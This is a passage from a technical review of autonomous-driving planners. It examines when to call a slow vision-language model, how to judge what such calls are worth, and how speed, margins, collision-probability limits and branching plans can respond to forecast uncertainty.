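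The gate's inputs are a summary of the current scene, the similarity between that summary and the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. It doesn't measure the spread of trajectories. A recurrent network lets it take earlier frames into account. In training, the gate first learns to imitate the fixed query schedule that gave the highest driving score for each scene. These schedules range from a query in every frame to none at all. Reinforcement learning then improves on them, with a small penalty for every query.

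The test covers 14 types of difficult scenario from nuPlan, in which simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

| Policy | Driving score | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the slow system | 62.05 | – |
| Random actions in the learned proportions | 62.79 | – |
| Query once, then always cache | 63.71 | – |
| Query every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| Query every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
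| Learned gate without drop | 66.71 | – |
| Learned gate | 67.28 | 0.32 s |

The learned gate queried in about 19% of frames, nearly as often as the five-frame schedule, and scored 3 points more in the same time. The gain therefore came from when it queried and when it ignored the answer, not from the number of queries. Removing drop lowered the score by 0.57 points.

Of the policies compared, the random one gives the clearest evidence about chattering. It queried about as often as the learned gate but scored lower than a policy that queried once and kept that guidance for the other 149 frames. Random actions also switch the guidance in and out of the plan from one frame to the next, and the low score suggests that this switching does more damage than old guidance.

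A much simpler rule, using a fixed query schedule for each type of scenario, scores almost as well as the learned gate. *ASSCG* lists the best schedule for each of 14 scenario types. For example, it was best to query every frame behind a long vehicle, every 20 frames when waiting for a pedestrian, and never in scenarios with high lateral acceleration. The 14 best scores average 66.6, only 0.7 below the learned gate. That average is somewhat inflated because the schedules were chosen using the test scenarios themselves. Still, an engineer who can recognise the type of scenario might get much of the benefit from a lookup table. More than four-fifths of the learned gate's improvement over querying every frame comes from lane changes, setting off straight through traffic lights, and pick-up and drop-off areas.

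The penalty per query replaces the threshold as the control for the budget, and it is an awkward one to set.

| Penalty per query | Share of frames with a query | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 52% | 67.25 |
| 0.0010 | 19% | 67.28 |
| 0.0015 | 18% | 66.90 |
| 0.0020 | 12% | 65.61 |

Doubling the penalty from 0.0005 removed almost two-thirds of the queries with no loss in performance, while the next increase removed hardly any more. An engineer could not have predicted these query rates from the penalties, and so would have to train several gates and measure each to meet a fixed limit on queries. With a spread threshold, the engineer could instead choose a different percentile of the spread values from logged drives.

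One result weighs against using uncertainty as the main signal. When the gate also received a measure of the fast planner's confidence, the score rose only from 67.28 to 67.33, and the gate queried slightly more often. *ASSCG* suggests that confidence adds little because this fast planner already weighs its candidates by probability. That may not hold for other planners, and confidence in the shortlisted candidates differs from the distance between them. But the gate did well without either measure. The paper also describes an earlier planner, VLMPlanner, for which none of several rules based on scene complexity beat calling the slow system in every frame. The slow system may not be able to help in every difficult scene.

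### Running the slow system all the time

A reasoning model can run without a gate if it is small enough. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a two-billion-parameter vision-language model about twice a second regardless of traffic, while a fast controller uses the model's latest output to plan about ten times a second.

The slow model keeps four written hypotheses about the scene, for example that a cyclist near a crossing will cross or will stay put. After each new observation, it rewrites them and scores how well each fits the observation. A hypothesis with weight w and score s gets a new weight of w × exp(s/β), where β is a constant, and the system then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The controller receives a weighted mixture of all four, so it doesn't have to commit to one explanation early.

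Updating the hypotheses takes 120 ms and running the controller takes 45 ms. When the controller waited for an update at every step, a step took 177.0 ms on average. Updating only every second step cut this average to 94.7 ms, every fourth step to 65.5 ms, and every sixth to 57.1 ms, all on one shared graphics card. The last three averages are within the 100 ms available per step when planning ten times a second.

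Updating twice a second uses the graphics card about 24% of the time, even on an empty road, but the load is constant and the guidance has a maximum age. If an update starts every 0.5 s and takes 0.12 s, the guidance is never based on images more than 0.62 s old, which is 9.3 m of travel at 15 m/s. A fixed schedule also has no threshold to set wrongly, and a narrow spread cannot keep the slow system switched off. The slow system in *ASSCG* takes roughly 0.6 s per call, so it could not run twice a second on the same hardware.

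On Bench2Drive, tracking the hypotheses raised the driving score from 68.50 to 81.37, compared with a version that interpreted every scene afresh. The gain was 20.0 points at junctions without traffic lights, where other drivers' intentions matter most. A version that started with two hypotheses, "go straight" and "stop", scored 70.00. The full version started with four, adding slowing down and changing lane, so much of the improvement may come from the wider choice of manoeuvres rather than the tracking. Shi and colleagues did not compare continuous updates with a gated version of the same system.

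In Shi and colleagues' examples, waiting often resolves an ambiguity. The entropy of the weights starts near its maximum of 1.39 nats, and in three of the four scenes it falls as the car gathers evidence. In the fourth, an accident at night, the leading hypothesis never gets much beyond a weight of 0.6. The system currently only records this entropy, but high values could be used to trigger more frequent updates. Shi and colleagues name the fixed update rate as a limitation and plan to adapt it to the traffic. A threshold on the entropy would first need its own calibration, because they describe the weights as relative support for each hypothesis, not as calibrated probabilities.

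## Checking whether the extra computation improves the plan

Calling the slow system is worth the time only if the scene is uncertain, a better answer would change what the car does, and the slow system can supply that answer before the car has to act. Spread is evidence only about the first condition, so a gate can pick out the uncertain scenes perfectly and still never improve the plan.

### What a call is worth

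Let J be the cost of the next few seconds of driving, counting lost time, discomfort and collisions. The value of a call is

V = E[J without the call] − E[J with the call] − cost of the delay

Suppose that yielding to the oncoming car at the junction carries a penalty of 5 units. Driving on carries no penalty unless that car turns left across the ego vehicle's path, in which case the penalty is 100. The forecast gives the left turn a probability of 0.25, so driving on has an expected penalty of 25 and the planner yields. If the slow system always predicted the driver's choice correctly, the ego vehicle would yield only a quarter of the time, and the expected penalty would fall from 5 to 1.25. Calling the slow system would therefore reduce the expected penalty by 3.75 units, before subtracting the penalty for the delay.

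If the slow system is right only 80% of the time, the probability of a left turn is still 0.077 after it predicts none. Driving on would then have an expected cost of 7.7, so the planner yields whichever answer it gets, and the call is worth nothing. With these costs, the slow system has to be right more than 86% of the time to change the plan. At 95%, the call is worth 2.4 units, and a delay with a higher cost than that cancels the benefit. The endpoint spread is 11.3 m in all of these cases.

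A wide spread can also have no bearing on the plan. For example, a car 200 m ahead may be approaching a roundabout, with predicted trajectories that leave by three different exits. If the ego vehicle turns off after 50 m, its plan is the same whichever exit the other car takes, so extra computation would take time without improving it.

A call can be far more useful when the spread is narrow. Suppose all six candidates keep a delivery van stationary at the kerb, so the fast planner passes it at full speed. If one such van in ten pulls out, and a collision carries a penalty of 100 units, passing has a true expected penalty of 10. A vision-language model might identify the vans that are about to leave from an indicator or turned front wheels. If it identified all of them, and the car slowed only for those at a penalty of 2 units each, the expected penalty would fall to 0.2. This reduction of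 9.8 units is more than twice what a perfect answer would achieve at the junction, but a gate based on spread would never make the call because the candidates agree.

The fast planner cannot use its own forecast to estimate the value of running the slow system on the van either. The forecast gives the van zero probability of pulling out, so no answer from the slow system seems likely to change the plan. Simulating the possible answers would miss the van for the same reason, but a gate trained on the results of past slow-system runs could in principle learn about such vans. Researchers have tried both simulation and trained gates.

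### SAGE-Drive and the benefit of reasoning

In November 2026, Rong and colleagues measured the benefit directly by planning every scene twice with the same four-billion-parameter model. In one run the model produced a trajectory immediately, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning before producing one. They took three frames from each of 499 driving clips, which gave 1,497 pairs of plans, and defined the benefit of reasoning as

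Δ = ADE without reasoning − ADE with reasoning

A positive Δ means reasoning brought the plan closer to the human driver's path over the next five seconds. This happened in 53.5% of the pairs, but the average benefit was close to zero because the losses in the rest nearly cancelled out the gains.

Their gate, SAGE-Drive, predicts Δ before the slow planner runs. Its main input is 67 measurements of the fast plan, such as speed, acceleration and changes in heading. Some versions add a summary of the camera images, laser scans and recent motion. The gate ranks the scenes by predicted benefit and sends the top ones to the slow planner. Rong and colleagues used 1,047 pairs for training, 225 for choosing between versions and 225 for the final test.

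| Method | Scenes with reasoning | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0% | 1.5279 m | 4.6590 m |
| Random selection | 20% | 1.5252 m | 4.6479 m |
| SAGE-Drive | 20% | 1.5191 m | 4.6315 m |
| Always reason | 100% | 1.5141 m | 4.6032 m |

SAGE-Drive obtained 64% of the improvement in average displacement error (ADE) with 20% of the calls, and about 95% with 35% of them. But the full improvement is only 1.4 cm, less than 1% of the error, and SAGE-Drive beats random selection by 0.6 cm.

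A 20% budget on 225 test pairs allows 45 calls. The average lead of 0.6 cm adds up to about 1.4 m over the whole test set, so a 1.4 m change in a single scene could account for the entire lead. Rong and colleagues attribute the improvement to high-benefit scenes near the top of the ranking, where several of the gains were large.

The timing of the benefit is also odd. Reasoning helped most clearly in the first second of the plan, and the average benefit then faded towards zero. But SAGE-Drive did almost the same as random selection over short horizons and beat it mainly over longer ones, where the results were least certain.

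Much of Δ may be chance. Most clips contained both gains and losses among their three frames, and frames from the same clip agreed no more often than random ones would. If the benefit came from the situation on the road, neighbouring frames should usually agree. Running both modes several times on the same frame would show how much of Δ changes from run to run, which no gate can predict. *ASSCG* suggests that the situation does matter, since a fixed schedule for each type of scenario did almost as well as its learned gate, but it measured driving in simulation rather than distance from a recorded path.

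The main baselines were never reasoning, always reasoning, and choosing at random when to reason. None of them used spread, so the results don't show that predicted benefit is a better trigger than spread. A speed-based rule appeared only in a secondary comparison, where its largest gain came at the 20% budget.

The test was open-loop, with the usual limits of displacement error. It also did not account for delay, so Δ is the benefit reasoning would have if it took no time. When Rong and colleagues imposed a deadline on the slow planner, the share of scenes it could handle rose sharply only as the deadline approached 22 s. The plan covers 5 s, and a car at 15 m/s travels 330 m in 22 s.

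A car on the road also cannot rank a complete test set, because it has to decide about each scene before it sees the next. A deployed version would instead need a threshold on the predicted benefit.

### Estimating the planning gain by simulation

SIGMA, the system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, estimates how much a better answer could improve the plan before it requests one from its slow system, a large vision-language model in the cloud. The car itself uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan and carries out only the beginning of it.

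1. The car's object detector assigns each object a confidence score and a Gaussian distribution over its position and size. An object with a confidence below 0.8 may be of an unknown type, so the scene becomes a candidate for a call.
2. The planner enlarges every obstacle until it covers the object's likely positions, and then finds the best plan around the enlarged obstacles. The cost of this cautious plan is J₀. It counts deviation from the reference path, control effort and abrupt changes of control, while collision avoidance is a constraint.
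3. A simulation draws K plausible sets of obstacle positions. For each set, it finds the best plan and its cost Jᵢ, as if the uncertainty had disappeared.
4. The expected planning gain is the weighted average saving, where the weights wᵢ correct for any positions that the simulation draws too often:

 EPG = Σᵢ wᵢ (J₀ − Jᵢ)/J₀ ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ

5. SIGMA subtracts a cost for the call and a cost for the predicted delay. It makes the call only if the remainder exceeds a threshold and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the first obstacle that could require a decision.
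6. When the answer arrives, the car checks that it came in time, fits the car's current position, stays on drivable road and leads to a feasible plan. If it passes, the planner follows the new reference path. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

If J₀ is 50 and four equally weighted draws give costs of 50, 48, 30 and 20, the savings are 0%, 4%, 40% and 60%, and the expected gain is 26%. If the uncertain object is too far away to affect the plan, every draw gives a cost of 50 and the gain is zero, no matter how uncertain the object's position is.

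The calculation assumes that the slow system will resolve the uncertainty completely, so it gives the value of a perfect answer. As the junction example shows, an imperfect answer can be worth much less. The formula also assumes that the cautious plan is safe in every draw, so it measures what the car could save by being less cautious, not the collisions it could avoid.

If the detector misses an object, no draw contains it. The scene never becomes a candidate if the detector misclassifies an unknown object with high confidence. In a test with object types absent from training, 39% of the unknown objects scored at or above the confidence threshold.

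*Not All Uncertainty Matters* tests SIGMA in CARLA against a car that never calls the cloud and one that calls it at fixed intervals. Most scenarios contain stationary obstacles that the car's own detector cannot recognise, such as traffic cones and a rubbish bin. The last scenario is a crossroads with an unrecognised truck moving at 4 m/s. The table shows average time to the finish.

| Scenario | No calls | Fixed-period calls | SIGMA |
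|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects, 6 m/s | 25.9 s | 24.1 s | 22.4 s |
| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |
| Crossroads with moving truck | failed | 23.4 s | 17.3 s |

SIGMA was slower than fixed-period calls in scenarios with at most one unknown object, but faster in the harder ones. At the crossroads, it made a call while following the truck and then overtook the truck, which cut the finish time by 26.2%. In the scenario with four unknown objects, it made two calls, compared with four on the fixed schedule.

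Some of that advantage depends on the schedule chosen for comparison. In the four-object scenario, lengthening the fixed interval from 5 s to 5.5 s reduced the finish time from 24.1 s to 23.5 s, which removed about a third of SIGMA's lead. With two unknown objects, SIGMA's success rate was more than 6% above that of the next best method, but each setting had only 30 runs, so the difference is about two runs.

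SIGMA starts from uncertainty in perception, not from the spread of candidate trajectories. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* leaves ambiguous trajectory forecasts to future work. The paper's driving tests show that timing calls to the cloud by expected gain can work better than making them on a fixed schedule, but they don't include a comparison with calling the cloud whenever uncertainty is high.

An engineer could apply the same idea to trajectory forecasts. The fast planner would find one plan acceptable for all the oncoming car's candidate trajectories, then a separate plan for each candidate as if it were certain. At the junction, the common plan has a planning cost of 5 and the separate plans average 1.25, a gain of 75%. For the car at the distant roundabout, the gain is zero. Four candidates would require five runs of the fast planner, which may be practical when one slow call takes seconds.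 This would filter out irrelevant spread but would still miss the van.

### Gates that learn from outcomes

AdaDrive, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, learns when to call a language model by planning with and without it during training. If L_fast and L_LLM are the errors of the two plans, and π is 1 when the gate makes a call and 0 when it does not, the loss is

L = π (L_LLM + γ) + (1 − π) L_fast  γ = max(d − (L_fast − L_LLM), 0)

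The penalty γ discourages calls that help only a little. Training favours a call whenever it reduces the error by more than 0.15, which is half the margin d of 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues describe as the improvement a call must bring. If a call reduces the error by g, and g is below d, the loss with the call is L_fast + d − 2g, which is lower than L_fast when g exceeds d/2. Replacing γ with a constant penalty of 0.3 would make the actual margin 0.3.

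In closed-loop CARLA tests on short routes, AdaDrive called the language model in 28% of steps. It drove about as well as a version that called the model in every step, while using 62% less arithmetic. Its driving score was 5.6% higher than that of a version that called the model at fixed intervals, in 25% of steps. These two versions called the model at similar rates, so the comparison supports the view that the timing of calls matters.

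The calls to the model clustered at turns and junctions, so a simple rule of calling it there might have done as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. The benchmark also gives the car its route as written instructions, so some calls at turns may have helped the car interpret those instructions rather than the traffic.

AdaDrive also uses the gate's confidence to decide how much weight to give the language model's output. On the shortest routes, the driving score was 71.9 without the language model, 77.9 with gated calls at full weight, and 80.9 when the weight varied with the gate's confidence.

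*AdaThinkDrive* trains one model to produce a trajectory either directly or after written reasoning. It sorts scenes by whether the car is near a road boundary and whether any object could affect its decision. Level 1 scenes meet neither condition, Level 2 scenes meet one and Level 3 scenes meet both. After imitation training, the model did better without reasoning at Level 1 and with reasoning at Levels 2 and 3.

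Reinforcement learning then rewards direct answers at Level 1 and reasoning at the other levels, unless the results contradict the label. The model produces 12 answers for each scene. Training reverses the label only if the other mode has a higher average score, that average is above 0.9 out of 1, and most of the 12 answers already use that mode. The last condition makes the labels hard to overturn, because the model must already choose the other mode most of the time before it gets any reward for doing so.

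*AdaThinkDrive* scored 90.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.9 for a model trained to always reason and 88.3 for one trained to never reason. It took 14% less time than the model that always reasons.

| Scenes | Baseline | Baseline score | *AdaThinkDrive* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (simple) | Never reasons | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| Level 3 (challenging) | Always reasons | 87.8 | 89.8 |

Most of these gains probably come from better planning rather than better decisions about when to reason. *AdaThinkDrive* answered directly in 84% of simple scenes, as the baseline did. If reasoning in the other 16% produced the whole 2.2-point gain across simple scenes, it would have to add an average of about 14 points per scene. In challenging scenes, *AdaThinkDrive* reasoned 96% of the time. Answering directly in the other 4% would have to add an average of 50 points per scene to produce the 2.0-point difference.

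A fairer test runs the same trained model in each mode, answering directly or reasoning first. *STEER* (2026) does this with a gate trained without difficulty labels, because a crowded scene may need no reasoning and a simple-looking one may need a lot. When the model is unsure which mode to use, training runs both and rewards the choice that scores higher. On NAVSIM, the model scored 89.9 when forced to answer directly, 90.8 when forced to reason, and 91.2 when it chose the mode.

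The average answer length implies that the model reasoned in about 61% of scenes. Choosing the same share of scenes at random would have given a score of about 90.5, so the gate added roughly 0.7 points for the same amount of computation. *STEER* also reports that its choices scored 1.8 points less on average than the better of the two modes in each scene, so a perfect gate would score about 93.0. No real gate could close that whole gap, because one mode sometimes scores higher only by chance.

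Even the direct answers took 2.4 s on the test hardware, and the adaptive model took an average of 5.1 s to plan the next 4 s of driving. NAVSIM scores each plan as if it were available immediately, and the other traffic follows the recording regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Neither *STEER* nor *AdaThinkDrive* penalizes delay in its reward, so both can learn to reason in scenes where the answer would come too late.

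*CAR-VLA* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by separating complexity from urgency, which it calls dynamic risk. Complexity depends on the road layout, traffic rules and visibility, while urgency depends on how soon a conflict with another road user could occur. A junction with confusing signs is complex but not urgent when there is no traffic, and a pedestrian stepping onto a plain straight road makes a simple scene urgent.

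| Scene | Mode | Average time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, not urgent | No written reasoning | 1.5 s | 22 m |
| Complex, not urgent | Full reasoning | 3.5 s | 52 m |
| Urgent, simple or complex | Short reasoning about the main hazard | 2.0 s | 30 m |

The distinction makes sense for a spread gate because an oncoming car that may turn produces a wide spread at both 100 m and 20 m, but there is time for a long answer only at 100 m. The short mode still takes 2 s, so an autonomous car facing an immediate hazard has to rely on its fast planner or emergency braking.

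CAR-VLA scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark and 90.3 on its second version, but these scores don't show that separating complexity from urgency helped. A larger model labelled the images for both factors, and CAR-VLA learned to reproduce those labels. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen mode gave the best plan in each type of scene. In their component tests, they varied the rewards and the first training stage, but never forced the model to use full reasoning in urgent scenes or none in complex ones.

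### A fair comparison at equal budget

None of these studies compares a spread gate with random, speed-based and learned-benefit gates at the same budget in closed loop. A builder can run that comparison in a simulator with the planners the car will use.

The engineer can start by measuring the value of individual calls. They save the simulator's state at perhaps 1,000 random moments and continue from each one with and without a call. When a call is made, its answer arrives after its real delay. The value of the call is the difference in driving cost between the two continuations. Each continuation is repeated with different random behaviour by other road users, so that one lucky run isn't mistaken for a benefit.

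The engineer then sorts the moments by spread. If the extra computation improves the plan no more in the widest tenth than it does on average, spread is a poor way to choose when to run it, and there is little reason to tune the spread threshold. The sample must include narrow forecasts, because otherwise the test will miss cases like the van. The engineer can train the learned gate on data collected in the same way on separate routes.

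In the full comparison, every gate uses the same fast planner and slow system, and calls the slow system on the same share of frames, such as 10%.

| Gate | When it makes a call | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random times, in bursts as long as the spread gate's | Whether timing matters at all |
| Speed | When the car's speed is in the range where calls helped most in training | Whether spread adds anything to speed |
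| Spread | When the candidates' spread exceeds a threshold | – |
| Learned benefit | When the predicted value of the call exceeds a threshold | Whether a trained gate is worth the extra work |

Runs with no calls to the slow system show whether it helps, and runs that call it as often as the hardware allows show how much it could add. The random gate needs bursts of calls as long as the spread gate's, because guidance that switches on and off every frame can do harm by itself, as the random policy in *ASSCG* suggests. These bursts are easy to produce by shifting the spread gate's recorded call times by a random amount.

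A threshold that produces a 10% call rate on recorded drives may produce 15% in closed loop, because the answers change how the car drives. The engineer therefore has to count calls during the closed-loop runs and adjust the thresholds until the call budgets match. If the car slows down while it waits for an answer, the test also needs a control run in which the car slows in the same way but the software discards the answer. Otherwise, the engineer may credit the slow system's answer with preventing a collision that the lower speed prevented.

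Collisions, progress and near misses need separate results, and so do junctions and open roads. If the fast planner has at-fault collisions in 9.3% of scenes, an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 7% requires about 2,200 independent runs per gate. Testing every gate on the same scenes with the same random traffic should reduce that number, because the engineer can then compare the gates scene by scene.

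If the spread gate does no better than the speed gate, the car should use the speed gate, which needs no candidate trajectories or calibration. If the learned gate does better than both, the engineer should repeat the test in a city that was not in the gate's training data, because its estimate of the benefit may be inaccurate on unfamiliar roads.

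## Adjusting speed and safety margins to the spread

A car can respond to an uncertain forecast by driving more cautiously, whether or not it also calls a slower model. Responses range from easing off the accelerator to stopping at the roadside, and each needs different information from the forecast.

| Response | What the car does | What it needs from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Keeps its stopping distance shorter than the distance to a possible conflict | Which candidates cross the ego path, where and when |
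| Larger margins | Leaves more room around each predicted position | Calibrated position error within each mode |
| Collision-probability limit | Rejects plans whose predicted risk is too high | Calibrated mode probabilities, including very small ones |
| Branching plan | Drives one first segment, then a different continuation for each outcome | A candidate for every outcome that matters, and an idea of when the outcome will be clear |
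| Worst-case plan | Prepares for the most harmful candidate, however unlikely | No implausible candidates |
| Stop or handover | Gives up the route | Few false alarms, and enough warning |

### Whether a candidate crosses the ego path

The formula for the gate's deadline, vt + v²/(2a), also gives a car's stopping distance if t is the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 35.6 m to stop from 15 m/s but only 17.5 m from 10 m/s.

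Suppose the ego vehicle is 50 m from the point where the oncoming car would cross its lane. At a steady 15 m/s, it has about 1.0 s before it can no longer stop short of that point. If it instead slows at a gentle 2 m/s², it reaches 10 m/s after 2.5 s with 18.75 m left, which is still enough room to stop. Slowing gives it 2.6 s to see what the other driver does. If that driver goes straight on and the ego vehicle speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 0.8 s.

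Slowing is worthwhile here only because one of the four candidates crosses the ego path. If the road to the oncoming car's left were on its right instead, the candidate that ended at (18, 12) would end at (18, −12). The endpoint spread would barely change, from 11.3 m to 11.1 m, so a rule based on raw spread would still brake, even though no candidate would cross the ego path and slowing would achieve nothing. Once the oncoming car has begun its left turn, all its candidates may end within a metre of one another, and the same rule would not brake even though the ego vehicle has to give way.

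Slowing down can also create a conflict by delaying the ego vehicle's arrival. At 15 m/s the vehicle reaches the crossing point in 3.3 s, but if it slows to 10 m/s it arrives at 4.4 s. If the other car would enter the lane at 4.5 s, slowing turns a comfortable gap into a near miss. The planner therefore has to check both the current plan and the slower one for conflicts.

### Lower speed and larger margins

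The stopping formula also gives a speed limit. If the nearest possible conflict is d metres away, the car can stop in time as long as its speed is at most

v_max = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

For a conflict 25 m away, the limit is 12.3 m/s. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of planning for events that may or may not happen, describes an e-scooter that uses a similar rule. Its controller caps the speed when a sudden obstacle shortens the distance available for braking.

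A speed limit of this kind doesn't need the exact probability of a conflict from the forecast, because it is based on where the conflict would occur. It still needs a minimum probability below which conflicts are ignored. Nearly every oncoming car could in principle swerve across the road, and a car that slowed for all of them would travel very slowly.

Only the within-mode variance should widen the safety margin around a predicted path. With a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction, the 90% region around the left turn has a radius of 2.15 m. Multiplying the 11.3 m endpoint spread by the same factor would give a radius of 24 m and block the road. The distance between modes calls for separate plans rather than a larger margin.

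Zheng and colleagues also describe a safety filter that enlarges its margin continuously as epistemic uncertainty grows, so the car becomes more careful gradually instead of switching abruptly to an emergency manoeuvre. They point out that the filter depends on good calibration. If the model underestimates its uncertainty on an unfamiliar input, the margin is too small when the car needs it. Conformal regions are one way to size such margins from measured errors.

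### EnDfuser's braking rule

Wintel and colleagues used a much cruder rule to adjust speed. Their system, EnDfuser, computes a planned speed for each of its 128 candidate trajectories by doubling the distance between the second and fourth positions, which are half a second apart. If the variance of those speeds exceeds a threshold λ, the rule sets the desired speed to zero. The best thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.4, and a variance of 0.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 m/s.

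Three trained models were tested nine times each in the CARLA simulator. The LAV benchmark uses towns that were not in the training data, while the Longest6 benchmark uses the training towns.

| Benchmark | Rule | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | None | 76.4 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV | λ = 0.4 | 78.1 | 98.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
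| LAV | λ = 0.3 | 77.1 | 98.7% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Longest6 | None | 62.6 | 91.8% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | λ = 0.4 | 61.9 | 90.1% | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6 | λ = 0.3 | 61.6 | 91.6% | 1.11 | 0.17 |

The gain of 1.7 points on LAV could easily be chance. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so even if all 27 runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.2. Using four denoising steps instead of two, with no braking rule, also gave a score of 78.1, at 25.9 frames per second instead of 29.0.

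To check whether the rule braked at the right moments or merely made the car slower, Wintel and colleagues lowered the car's speed everywhere by 0.5 or 1.0 km/h. The larger reduction raised the LAV score about as much as the rule did but caused more timeouts, so they conclude that the rule is more likely to brake in dangerous situations. This is plausible, but the car averaged only 8.2 km/h on LAV, so the comparison provides little evidence about braking at ordinary road speeds.

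One of their figures is also hard to reconcile with the rest. They report a variance above 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6, or fewer than seven frames. A rule that acted so rarely could hardly change the collision rate over 36 routes. If 0.001 is a fraction rather than a percentage, the limit is 700 frames, which is more plausible.

They then inspected the 100 highest peaks in one Longest6 evaluation. Of these, 83 involved other road users and 17 had no visible cause. Seven scenes contained a collision and nine more contained other unsafe driving. So the signal does pick out busy moments, but stopping at most of these peaks would not prevent a crash.

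EnDfuser drives along a randomly chosen candidate trajectory, so when the planned speeds differ, it may pick an extreme one. The rule may help partly by cancelling that choice. Wintel and colleagues did not compare the rule with taking the median speed.

### Limits on collision probability

A chance constraint allows a plan only if its predicted probability of collision stays below a limit ε. At the junction, the other car has a 0.25 probability of turning left, which is above any sensible limit, so the planner must reject plans that would collide with the turning car. The autonomous car can cross as planned once new observations lower the probability of collision below ε.

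A limit on collision probability depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to calibrate. If the model gives a 0.8% probability to a turn that would cause a collision, but drivers make that turn 2.4% of the time, a 1% limit lets the car accept a 2.4% risk. A 1% limit is also far too loose for a road car. A car that made 100 independent crossings at that risk would have a 63% chance of at least one collision. With a limit of one in a million, an engineer would need about three million comparable crossings without a collision to be 95% confident that the car met it.

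Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a 1% limit for a small quadcopter flying around a walking person. Their lasting contribution is the way the forecast widens when the person stops behaving as the model expects. They assume that the person chooses action u with probability

P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(u′))

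where Q(u) is how well the action serves the person's presumed goal and the sum runs over all available actions. A large β means that the person nearly always takes the best action. With β near zero, all actions are almost equally likely. Researchers had usually read β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model.

Suppose a walker can head straight for the goal or veer to either side, and veering adds 0.3 m to the walk. With β = 10, the model gives the straight step a probability of 0.91. With β = 0.05, it gives each of the three steps a probability of about a third. If the robot starts by assigning each β a probability of 50%, one veering step cuts the probability of β = 10 to 12%, and a second cuts it to 2%. A straight first step would have raised it only to 73%. The forecast therefore widens quickly after a surprising step and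 narrows more slowly afterwards, which is safer than the reverse. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive version with versions that used fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When the robot knew the person's goal and there were no obstacles, all three versions did about equally well.
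- When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive version kept further away from them and still reached its goal sooner than the other two.
- When people headed for a destination missing from the model, the distances were similar but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

Constant caution was therefore worse than being cautious only when needed, at least in a room with one person. The method has two weaknesses for driving. It assumes that people ignore the robot, and it treats the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole trajectory. Ten moments at 0.9% each would pass a 1% limit, even though the total risk would be 8.6% if the risks at each moment were independent. Fisac and colleagues accept this underestimate because the robot keeps replanning.

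*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) used the same idea with only two confidence levels. The designer sets the lower level according to how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when its model fits badly.

### Plans that share a first segment

A single trajectory has to suit every future at once. A branching plan avoids this by using one shared trunk for the next moment and a separate continuation for each outcome. In the formulation of Zheng and colleagues, the planner minimises

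Σ_b w_b J_b

where J_b is the cost of branch b and w_b its weight. Every branch has to satisfy the safety constraints, and all branches must use the same controls until the car can tell the outcomes apart. The car carries out only the first step before it plans again.

At the junction, the trunk is the gentle slowing described above. If the other driver goes straight, the ego vehicle speeds up again and loses about 0.8 s. If the other driver turns, the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and loses about 6 s, plus any time spent waiting. With a turn probability of 0.25, the average loss is about 2.1 s. A planner that stopped gently at every such junction would lose about 7 s each time.

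The branch probabilities affect comfort and progress, but the safety constraints apply to unlikely branches too. A branching plan is therefore less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities than a chance constraint is. But it doesn't protect against outcomes that the predictor left out, because it has no branches for them.

In practice the planner also has to drop branches at some point. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats a behaviour as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95. A planner that then dropped the alternatives could ignore a left turn with a probability of 0.04, which would break even a 1% collision limit.

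The branching time is the other delicate choice. If the planner assumes that the driver's intention will be clear within 0.9 s, the car can hold 15 m/s, but it has to brake at once if the intention is still unclear by then. If the planner assumes 4 s, the trunk has to be safe for 4 s in case the driver turns, and the car slows more than it needs to. Zheng and colleagues report that some recent planners choose this time online.

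*CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects a branching planner to a predictor with six modes. The planner builds a root trajectory that must be safe for all predicted modes until a branching time, which is later than the next replanning step. It then adds one continuation for each mode. The optimiser uses a probability-weighted average of the predicted ego paths only as its first guess.

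In the published formulas, the cost gives every branch equal weight, so an improbable mode influences the root as much as a probable one. The planner also keeps the car inside a corridor that, according to the paper, widens as the predicted position becomes more uncertain. But a larger safety margin would require a narrower corridor, so either the description or the rule seems to be backwards.

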